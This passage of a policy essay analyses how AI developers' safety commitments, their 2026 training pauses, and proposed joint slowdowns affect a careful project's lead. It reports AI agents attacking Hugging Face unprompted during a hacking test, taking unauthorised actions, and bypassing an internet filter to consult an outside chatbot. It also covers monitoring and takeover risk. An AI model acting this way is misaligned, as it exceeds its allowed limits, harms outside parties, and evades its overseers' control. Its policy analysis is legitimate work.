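| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Doesn't adopt similar protections | Nothing firm, since its own adoption may depend on others |
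| Anthropic's policy (July 2026) | Is far behind | To delay until it can show the risk is contained, or its lead is no longer significant |
| Anthropic's policy (July 2026) | Is close, and all such rivals have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| Anthropic's policy (July 2026) | Is close and careless | No delay, though it may choose one |

OpenAI's Charter would help a careful project most, because it would turn a competitor into an ally. If a careful project, a reckless project and OpenAI all have equal computing power, and OpenAI joins the careful project, the ratio of careful to reckless compute rises from 1 to 2. In the earlier example, that lengthens the window from one month to six. But OpenAI would have to agree that the other project was careful and close to success, and each company has a strong financial reason to believe that it should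 be the one to finish.

The clause in the Preparedness Framework, by contrast, lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. Before relaxing its requirements, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has really changed, publicly acknowledge that it is relaxing them, and judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Even so, the most careless developer's safeguards would set the minimum for OpenAI's. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

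In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to stop training a model that reached certain capabilities until adequate protections were in place, whatever other companies did. It dropped this promise in version 3.0, in February 2026. Semafor reports that one executive explained the change by saying unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do its safety research. It admits that this has not happened yet. In Gan's model, by contrast, one lab's restraint reduces the total risk, but the model assumes the labs are alike, so it leaves out the harm Anthropic fears from a less careful company taking the lead.

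*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes another justification. Under the old policy, reaching a threshold could force a costly pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had reached one. The new policy creates a similar problem because Anthropic must delay only while it believes it has a significant lead, so it has a reason to believe that it doesn't.

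The policy doesn't specify how long a significant lead is. Suppose Anthropic set the minimum at two months. With the median lead of 2.8 months over another developer, it would delay for less than four weeks before the promise lapsed. With a lead of 6.5 months, the gap to Chinese developers, it would delay for up to four and a half months. Anthropic also needs clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

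The promise to delay applies only to what Anthropic calls a *highly capable* model. A model qualifies if AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and seems likely to speed it up further. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

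That sounds close to the threshold, but the threshold is based on how fast overall capability is improving compared with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. In July, Anthropic also said the threshold isn't met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors offset this and overall progress stays steady.

Anthropic's policy does not commit the company to delay when a rival is close and reckless, as in the original argument. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Its later delays were voluntary.

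### What they did in 2026

Most of the year's pauses and delays followed a series of incidents. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Anthropic found that its models had also taken unauthorised actions during tests.

| What the developer did | How long | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
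| Anthropic kept Mythos from general release | February to June | The model's hacking ability |
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning | Two weeks in August | To strengthen monitoring and containment |
| OpenAI put its largest reinforcement learning run on hold | Until 28 August | To study signs of misalignment |
| Anthropic halted outside hacking evaluations and paused some training environments | Several weeks in the summer | To add monitoring and isolate its agents better |
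| OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models | From September, with no fixed length | An agent had got round limits on internet access |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To protect its weights and improve its alignment |
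| Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models | No fixed length | To get better at detecting misuse |

Anthropic probably lost its public lead by holding back Mythos. OpenAI released a model at nearly the same level 47 days before Anthropic did. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

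But Anthropic's own staff could use the model throughout. The company gave up sales and prestige but could still work on the next model. Holding back a release can prevent misuse and distillation, but it doesn't by itself give the company more time to understand one system before it builds another, the way a pause in training can.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed its August pauses to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that a new model, Astra, might have crossed the highest danger level for hacking in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its safeguards. It had not been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and it now requires closer monitoring of its most capable training runs.

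The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers, a safety tax that continues after the pause. If it applied to all the training in the earlier example, a careful project with the same computing power as its rival would need 12 months instead of 10. It would finish a month too late, because the rival would have its planner in month 11. The actual overhead is lower. In *Will Anthropic slow down?* (2026), the journalist Alex Heath points out that the 20% applies only to the inference (running a model to produce outputs) that OpenAI monitors, not to all its internal inference.

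Two weeks is a sixth of the median lead of 84 days. OpenAI restarted its largest run ten days after announcing the pauses and began releasing Astra six days later. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause but argued that companies should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than a fixed number of weeks. A pause is less useful without people who know how to use it, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) also reports that several people who had led safety work at OpenAI had recently left, including its head of safety systems.

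**Anthropic's summer pauses.** Anthropic slowed down at about the same time as OpenAI, so OpenAI's pause gave it little chance to pull ahead. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and assigned its pretraining researchers to security and safeguards. Product teams stopped developing new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria, which is closer to what Toner asked for than a fixed pause.

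Both companies had endorsed a public letter in favour of pacing AI development, and some people in the industry credited the letter for the pauses, according to Fortune (2026). Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, said that next time the companies should act before an incident instead of after one.

**OpenAI's September pause.** Another incident followed within weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent had bypassed an internet filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused most work with its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests.

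OpenAI's competitors evidently didn't wait for it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to the partisan website Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last of these ranked first on an index of coding agents, though a top ranking isn't the same as a lead.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

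On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it was also building computing systems that would protect model weights better.

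Anthropic also delayed the full use of a frontier model inside the company for longer than it had with Mythos. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Two weeks is about 15% of the three months that people needed to study each new system in the earlier example.

Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half the median lead, and at the usual pace of progress, it is enough time for a developer's models to become able to do software tasks that are about 27% longer. But Amodei thinks it would take an extra year or two to greatly reduce the risk, and even one year is nearly nine times as long as this delay.

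Part of the delay may pay for itself, because better security protects the lead from theft. Let *L* be the lead, *c* the length of the delay, and *q* the chance that, without the extra security, a rival steals the model and wipes out the lead. If the work removes this risk entirely, the delay increases the expected lead when

$$L-c>L(1-q),\quad\text{that is, when}\quad q>\frac{c}{L}.$$

A six-week delay to improve security is worthwhile against a Chinese developer 6.5 months behind if the chance of theft is above about 21%, and against an American rival 12 weeks behind if the chance is above 50%. In practice, the security work won't remove all the risk, which raises these thresholds, but it will also protect later models, which lowers them.

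At the end of November, it was too early to tell whether the delay had let rivals get ahead. Pretraining hadn't started, and the delay's effect will show only when the finished model comes out. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose by almost 16% on the day of the announcement, so investors didn't seem worried. But index funds had to buy the shares that day, as Tech Trenches points out, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

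Outsiders have confirmed much less than the companies have announced. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and studied the pace of Anthropic's research, but the length and purpose of most of these pauses are known only from the companies' accounts. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when it starts pretraining.

In a filing for its stock market listing on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. The filing is a partial check on this claim because a false statement there could have had legal consequences, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something.

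Evaluators working inside the company could check the dates and what the staff did with the time. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised evaluators the kind of access employees have, but Mowshowitz says they have provided less, partly to protect their trade secrets. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, and Anthropic itself will decide whether it is satisfied.

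## What must happen before the lead runs out

If a careful project finishes a safe system before its rivals, they can still carry on with their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that someone else then builds the dangerous system "3 months or 2 years later". Three months is close to the median lead of one leading developer over the next, and two years is longer than any lead researchers have measured. In either case, the safe system has to change what happens outside the project before someone else builds the dangerous one.

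A careful project may cause a disaster if it uses its system too early, but if it waits too long, somebody less careful may cause one first. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI strategy, calls this the *deployment problem*. He suggests that cautious developers could warn others about the dangers, keep their methods from people who would misuse them, watch for dangerous projects, use safe AI for defence, and try to avoid races. A project with a reckless rival close behind could try to stop the rival, make its system safe, protect everyone else from it, or get all developers to slow down.

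### Stopping the rival

Cohen wanted imitators to police the world, if the careful project could run enough of them. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the blogger CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic has a similar plan. CA23 believes the company is racing to build the most capable AI it can control, and will then pause, use its lead for safety research, and gamble on a *pivotal act*, a single action that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI. Anthropic doesn't describe its strategy this way. CA23 expects the company's lead to be less than a month. Adding the 17 days from the earlier example, which used DeepSeek's figures for R1, would bring it to under seven weeks.

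Apart from the problem of time, nobody has given a company the right to shut down other companies' computers, and a government that did so abroad would be attacking another country. Rivals may also strike first. Rendall and colleagues warned that fear of a rival's decisive advantage could start a war. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the same fear could prevent one, because a state close to dominating others through AI should expect other states to sabotage its project, by hacking it or even bombing its data centres. They argue that this threat should deter states from trying, much as the threat of retaliation deters a nuclear attack.

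Sabotage of the careful project adds directly to *s*, the time it needs. An attack that takes its computers offline for three months would use up a typical lead over another American company. Sabotage could slow a reckless project just as much, but only if states can tell reckless projects from careful ones. An imitator and a planner can start from the same predictor, and the data centres training them look much alike from outside. A careful project therefore has a reason to let rivals inspect its work, even if it doesn't want to dominate anyone.

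### Helping the rival, or defending against it

Sharing safety methods, which is part of Amodei's race to the top, doesn't require stopping anyone. It could work well on a rival that is careless only because being careful is expensive or because the rival doesn't know how to be careful.

But every project that could build the planner has to adopt the method. If there are five such projects and each independently has an 80% chance of adopting it, the chance that all five do is only 33%. The projects least likely to adopt it are those that see no danger, like the reckless project in the original argument. By sharing the method, the careful project may also give away part of its lead, since a lot of research makes AI both safer and more capable.

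Defence doesn't require the rival's cooperation. For example, a careful project could use its system to find weaknesses in widely used software, so that people can repair them before the rival has a planner.

There may not be much time for this. In his September essay, Amodei worried about a group of agents as badly aligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

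After the careful project finds the weaknesses, the owners of the affected computers still have to install the repairs. If finding all the weaknesses takes one month and installing the repairs takes five, *s* is six months, and better AI can shorten only the month spent searching. Secure software also does little against a planner that gets what it wants by persuading people. Defence is therefore most promising against the first, weaker planners, and the careful project would need something else for the stronger ones that follow.

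### Slowing down together

If the careful project stops work for two months before it has a predictor, it loses two months of its lead. If all developers slow down together, it gains time instead. Suppose that, once the careful project has its predictor, everyone's work on making AI more capable takes *m* times as long, while safety work continues at its normal speed. The condition for avoiding preemption becomes

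$$s<m(L+p).$$

The careful project normally has about 3.4 months, which is the median lead of 2.8 months plus the 17 days the rival needs to build a planner. If the project's safe use of prediction takes nine months, the rival would have to slow to a little over a third of its normal speed. Because the rival itself must slow down, most proposals of this kind rely on governments.

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. Amodei followed it with essays in September and on 30 November. A few hours after the second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. AI Futures Project had already proposed an international slowdown in *AI 2040: Plan A*. In the week after the open letter, it drew up *How to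 pace the US frontier*, a set of measures that the United States could take first.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would enforce it | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, July | Nothing yet, since it asks for the means to slow down | Governments, with US support | Developing the tools is part of the request |
| Amodei, September | The rate of unchecked progress | Companies in democracies, with government help, and later other governments | Evaluators working inside companies |
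| Amodei, November | Models that are too capable for their safeguards, and the use of new models in AI research | A US agency | Tests, audits and evaluators inside companies |
| OpenAI, November | How far AI surpasses people | Not stated | Perplexity and other tests |
| AI Futures Project, US measures | Computing power for research, the models used in research, or risk | The US government | Auditors with access to internal systems |

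The open letter from frontier lab employees, as Mowshowitz quotes it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks only for US support for an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. The signatories wanted the option to slow development later, and wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). Some reports made the letter sound more drastic. Deseret News (2026) described it as a request to slow AI development until people can be sure of controlling it.

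The letter had 1,224 signatures at first and 1,376 by the time Deseret News covered it. At least a quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous. The signatories accepted that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the need for a slower pace with White House officials.

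In September, Amodei proposed three steps: placing evaluators inside each company, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The first step makes the others possible, because evaluators can confirm that a company is keeping its promises. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

Amodei's November essay turned these ideas into an outline for a US law. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, gives a full summary. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block both training and release. An agency (Amodei suggests CAISI) would set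 capability thresholds and the safety measures a company needs before it can pass each one.

Unlike a rule about releases, an agency's power to block training could stop a reckless project from turning its predictor into a planner. The agency would have to notice the danger in time, though, and training R1-Zero took only about eight days. Testing on this scale would also need a well-staffed agency, and IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI.

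**The waiting period.** Amodei also wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic's own version lasts 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) put both versions into AI Futures Project's model of AI progress in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37.

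The total delay is longer than the wait because each new generation of models has to go through the wait. Researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, and this limits the delay. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is about a third of a year. At the same rate of 2.1 days gained per day of waiting, gaining a year would take a wait of nearly six months. It would probably take longer, because the 14-day wait gained 2.6 days per day and the return seems to fall as the wait gets longer.

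A waiting period also does little to lengthen *p*, the time the reckless project needs to turn its predictor into a planner. The waiting period stops a company from using a new model to build the next one, but the reckless project may only need to train the model it already has.

Altman and Brockman of OpenAI propose limits on how much smarter AI becomes than people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants the test for the first threshold to focus on *monitorability*, or how well people can still oversee what the models are doing.

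To place the thresholds, OpenAI favours *perplexity*, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, using the same −log loss as Solomonoff's method:

$$\text{perplexity}=2^{\,\text{average loss in bits}}.$$

Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second. Its losses are 1 bit and 3 bits, for an average of 2, so its perplexity is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better predictor has a lower perplexity.

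OpenAI's main measure, perplexity, covers the predictor, which careful and reckless projects both have, but not the step that turns it into a planner. DeepSeek raised V3's score on the AIME from 15.6% to 77.9% by reinforcement learning alone. Measuring only V3's perplexity beforehand would not have revealed that improvement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A limit on perplexity would have to be combined with a limit on reinforcement learning or with tests of what the finished system can do.

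OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from its internal code. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They want a shared standard between companies, whereas Amodei wants a law. OpenAI does identify the problem such a standard has to solve. It says it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable rules, and that its September pause hurt its competitive position.

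**AI Futures Project's options.** AI Futures Project gives the most detail on enforcement. It calls its ideas tentative and suggests starting with the simplest:

1. *A temporary pause.* Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would leave none for training.
2. *Fixed shares of computing power.* A company might have to use at least 70% to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making AI more capable.
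3. *Older models for research.* Companies could use AI in their own AI research only if its training had finished at least, say, nine months earlier.
4. *A limit on risk.* Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below a set level.

Each option has loopholes. During a pause, a company could prepare training data for later. Under fixed shares, it could pay a customer to generate training data and send it back. AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, and would have auditors check what the computers were doing.

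Safety research is harder to police because it is difficult to separate from capabilities research. AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results of work done with the 25%, with some exceptions. A company that used this share to make its AI more capable would then do all the work itself and share the benefit with all its competitors. But foreign competitors could read the results too. The share would start at about 5%, small enough that it wouldn't matter much if companies misused all of it.

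The third option resembles Amodei's waiting period but lasts three to four and a half times as long. It slows AI most when AI is contributing most to research, so people who doubt that AI will speed up research much have less reason to oppose it. The public would also usually get a new model before the company could use it to build the next one.

AI Futures Project considers the fourth option the best if governments do it well. In its example, the chance of an AI takeover is 75% if companies go at full speed. The limit would allow an average risk of around 1% a month, reducing the total to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If the monthly figure applies to each of three companies and their risks are independent, the total reaches 40% after 17 months. Over a dangerous period of three years, it would reach 66%. A longer period would therefore need a lower monthly limit,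 and the assessors would have to measure differences in risk that nobody can yet measure.

### Whether followers slow down too

These US measures would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. If every American company had to obey the same limits, a careful American project's nearest unrestricted rival would usually be a Chinese developer, 6.5 months behind by release dates, instead of an American one 2.8 months behind. But the slowdown caused by the limits might use up those 6.5 months.

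ChinaTalk considers two versions of a slowdown. In the first, the government restricts what goes into AI development, such as computing power. In the second, companies keep developing at full speed but wait longer before releasing their models.

**Restricted inputs.** The earlier formula from IFP's figures adds 3.25 months of lead for each doubling of the compute ratio, so halving a company's computing power would shorten its lead by only 3.25 months. The table applies the formula to different restrictions, using the earlier estimates of 16 and 5 for the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. It leaves out copying and shows the eventual lead, not the effect in the first month.

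| Share of current research computing that American companies keep | Lead if the ratio is now 16 | Lead if the ratio is now 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 months | 7.5 months |
| 50% | 9.8 months | 4.3 months |
| 20% | 5.5 months | None |
| 5% | Rivals lead by 1 month | Rivals lead by 6.5 months |

AI Futures Project's second option would leave 5% of a company's total computing power for capabilities research. The group assumes the safety research would help capabilities about as much as another 5%. If a company now uses half its computing power for capabilities research, it would drop to the equivalent of 10%, which is a fifth of its current level (the 20% row). It would keep a lead of more than five months if the ratio is 16, and no lead if the ratio is 5.

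Copying shortens the lead at every level of restriction, but followers have less to copy when the leader's models improve more slowly. AI Futures Project likewise argues that Chinese companies would have weaker American models and algorithms to steal. ChinaTalk concludes that under restrictions the United States would lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it. That seems reasonable for moderate restrictions. Whether it holds for strict ones depends on a compute ratio estimated at anywhere from 5 to 16.

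A follower could also make up for copying less by doing more of its own research. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers would find efficient methods faster than American ones, since American companies can run more experiments. But the slowdown could give followers several extra years to find them.

**Delayed releases.** In ChinaTalk's other scenario, the leader's research continues unchanged but its models come out later. Suppose American companies are 8.5 months ahead internally and hold each model for two months before releasing it. If they then hold each model for six months longer, their internal lead stays at 8.5 months, but their released models are only half a month ahead of Chinese ones, so the lead appears to have almost gone.

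Chinese developers then have only older American models to copy, and their progress slows. If they gained nothing from copying, the internal lead would grow towards the 13 months in IFP's estimate. American companies hold their models for eight months before release, so their released models would be five months ahead, compared with 6.5 before the change. If the delay removed only half the benefit of copying, the internal lead would settle at about 10.8 months and the lead in released models at about 2.8.

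The delay would probably affect programming agents most, since Chinese developers have copied most in that area, according to ChinaTalk. Programming is also the ability that speeds up AI research most. But a follower that sees its models are nearly level with the leader's released ones might think it can win by deploying early, as the state that was behind did in Stafford and colleagues' model.

Delaying releases does little to restrain a reckless domestic project because, as ChinaTalk points out, a delay doesn't slow the growth of capabilities at all. A reckless American company could obey the rule and still build its planner internally, during the extra months when nobody outside could test its model. The careful project would also need limits on training or internal use, and those would reintroduce the disadvantage shown in the table.

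### Objections to a common limit

Some critics of joint pacing think it would do too much, and others think it would do too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some AI safety experts think Amodei's law would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. A ban would give a careful project far more time than a 60-day wait, but it would have to hold in every country that could build the system.

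Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A common limit tends to keep the leader ahead, so the leader gains from it even if its fears are sincere. Amodei also thinks self-regulation is not enough, which is one reason he wants a law.

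Smaller companies fear that the leaders would write that law. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that rules only large companies can afford to follow would shut out everyone else, according to Freedom Bunker. He also thinks Amodei gives too little attention to the officials who could block a model. AI Futures Project shares some of this concern. It warns that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, and says a limit on computing power would apply to all companies equally.

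The dispute over small companies depends partly on which models the law covers. Amodei says the regulation he supports applies entirely or mostly to the leading developers. But according to a complaint in Hot Air, draft legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress covers any model that takes at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Leading models now take about 10²⁷, so the draft would cover a model trained with 1% as much computation. California's and New York's laws set the threshold ten times as high as the draft does.

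Even the lower limit of 10²⁵ operations could miss capable systems. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. By that rule, pretraining Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with 42 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, took only about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer that trains efficiently or copies a leader's model can stay under a limit that a less efficient start-up would exceed. This is a reason to base the limit on tests of what a model can do, as Amodei's agency would.

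All the detailed proposals depend on evaluators who can look inside companies, and those evaluators may see too little. Mowshowitz doubts that mandatory risk reports would be hard to evade, since a company could write one version to satisfy the law and another for its own use. He also asks who would judge the reports and what would happen if they were inadequate. Hot Air argues that the organisations able to do this work have close financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Having the government pay and license evaluators would partly address that objection, but most people with the necessary skills would still come from a small field.

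The exemptions for safety work are also open to abuse. Tech Trenches notes that under Anthropic's 14-day rule, the company decides which research counts as safety work. A reckless project under a similar law would have an incentive to describe its planner research as safety work.

Hot Air's columnist thinks Chinese developers would ignore an American slowdown and refuse to admit Western auditors. After Amodei's September essay, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Two days before the essay, 33 researchers from Chinese companies and universities published a plan for AI that improves itself.

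China and the United States also show some sign of common ground. China's AI safety framework warns that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and the United States has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The two countries could use the hotline to report accidents, but not to confirm that nobody is training a planner. To confirm that, each would have to know where the other's AI chips are and be able to verify how they are being used. A careful project with a lead of a few months would need most of this in place before it had its predictor.

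**Legal authority.** Competition law makes it hard for rival companies to agree to hold back products. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. A law that sets the same limit for everyone would avoid this problem, because the companies wouldn't need to make a deal with each other.

AI Futures Project believes the US government could order a slowdown today with almost no preparation. A commenter at AI Futures Project disputes this, pointing out that no existing law mentions training runs or limits on capability. The government would have to rely on emergency powers, and the Supreme Court has ruled six to three that one such law doesn't authorise peacetime tariffs. If a court overturned the order after two months, the careful project would have gained only that much time.

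The government has already held back finished models. Fortune reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks because of export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. To stop a reckless project from building a planner, the government would have to act earlier, while the model was still in training.
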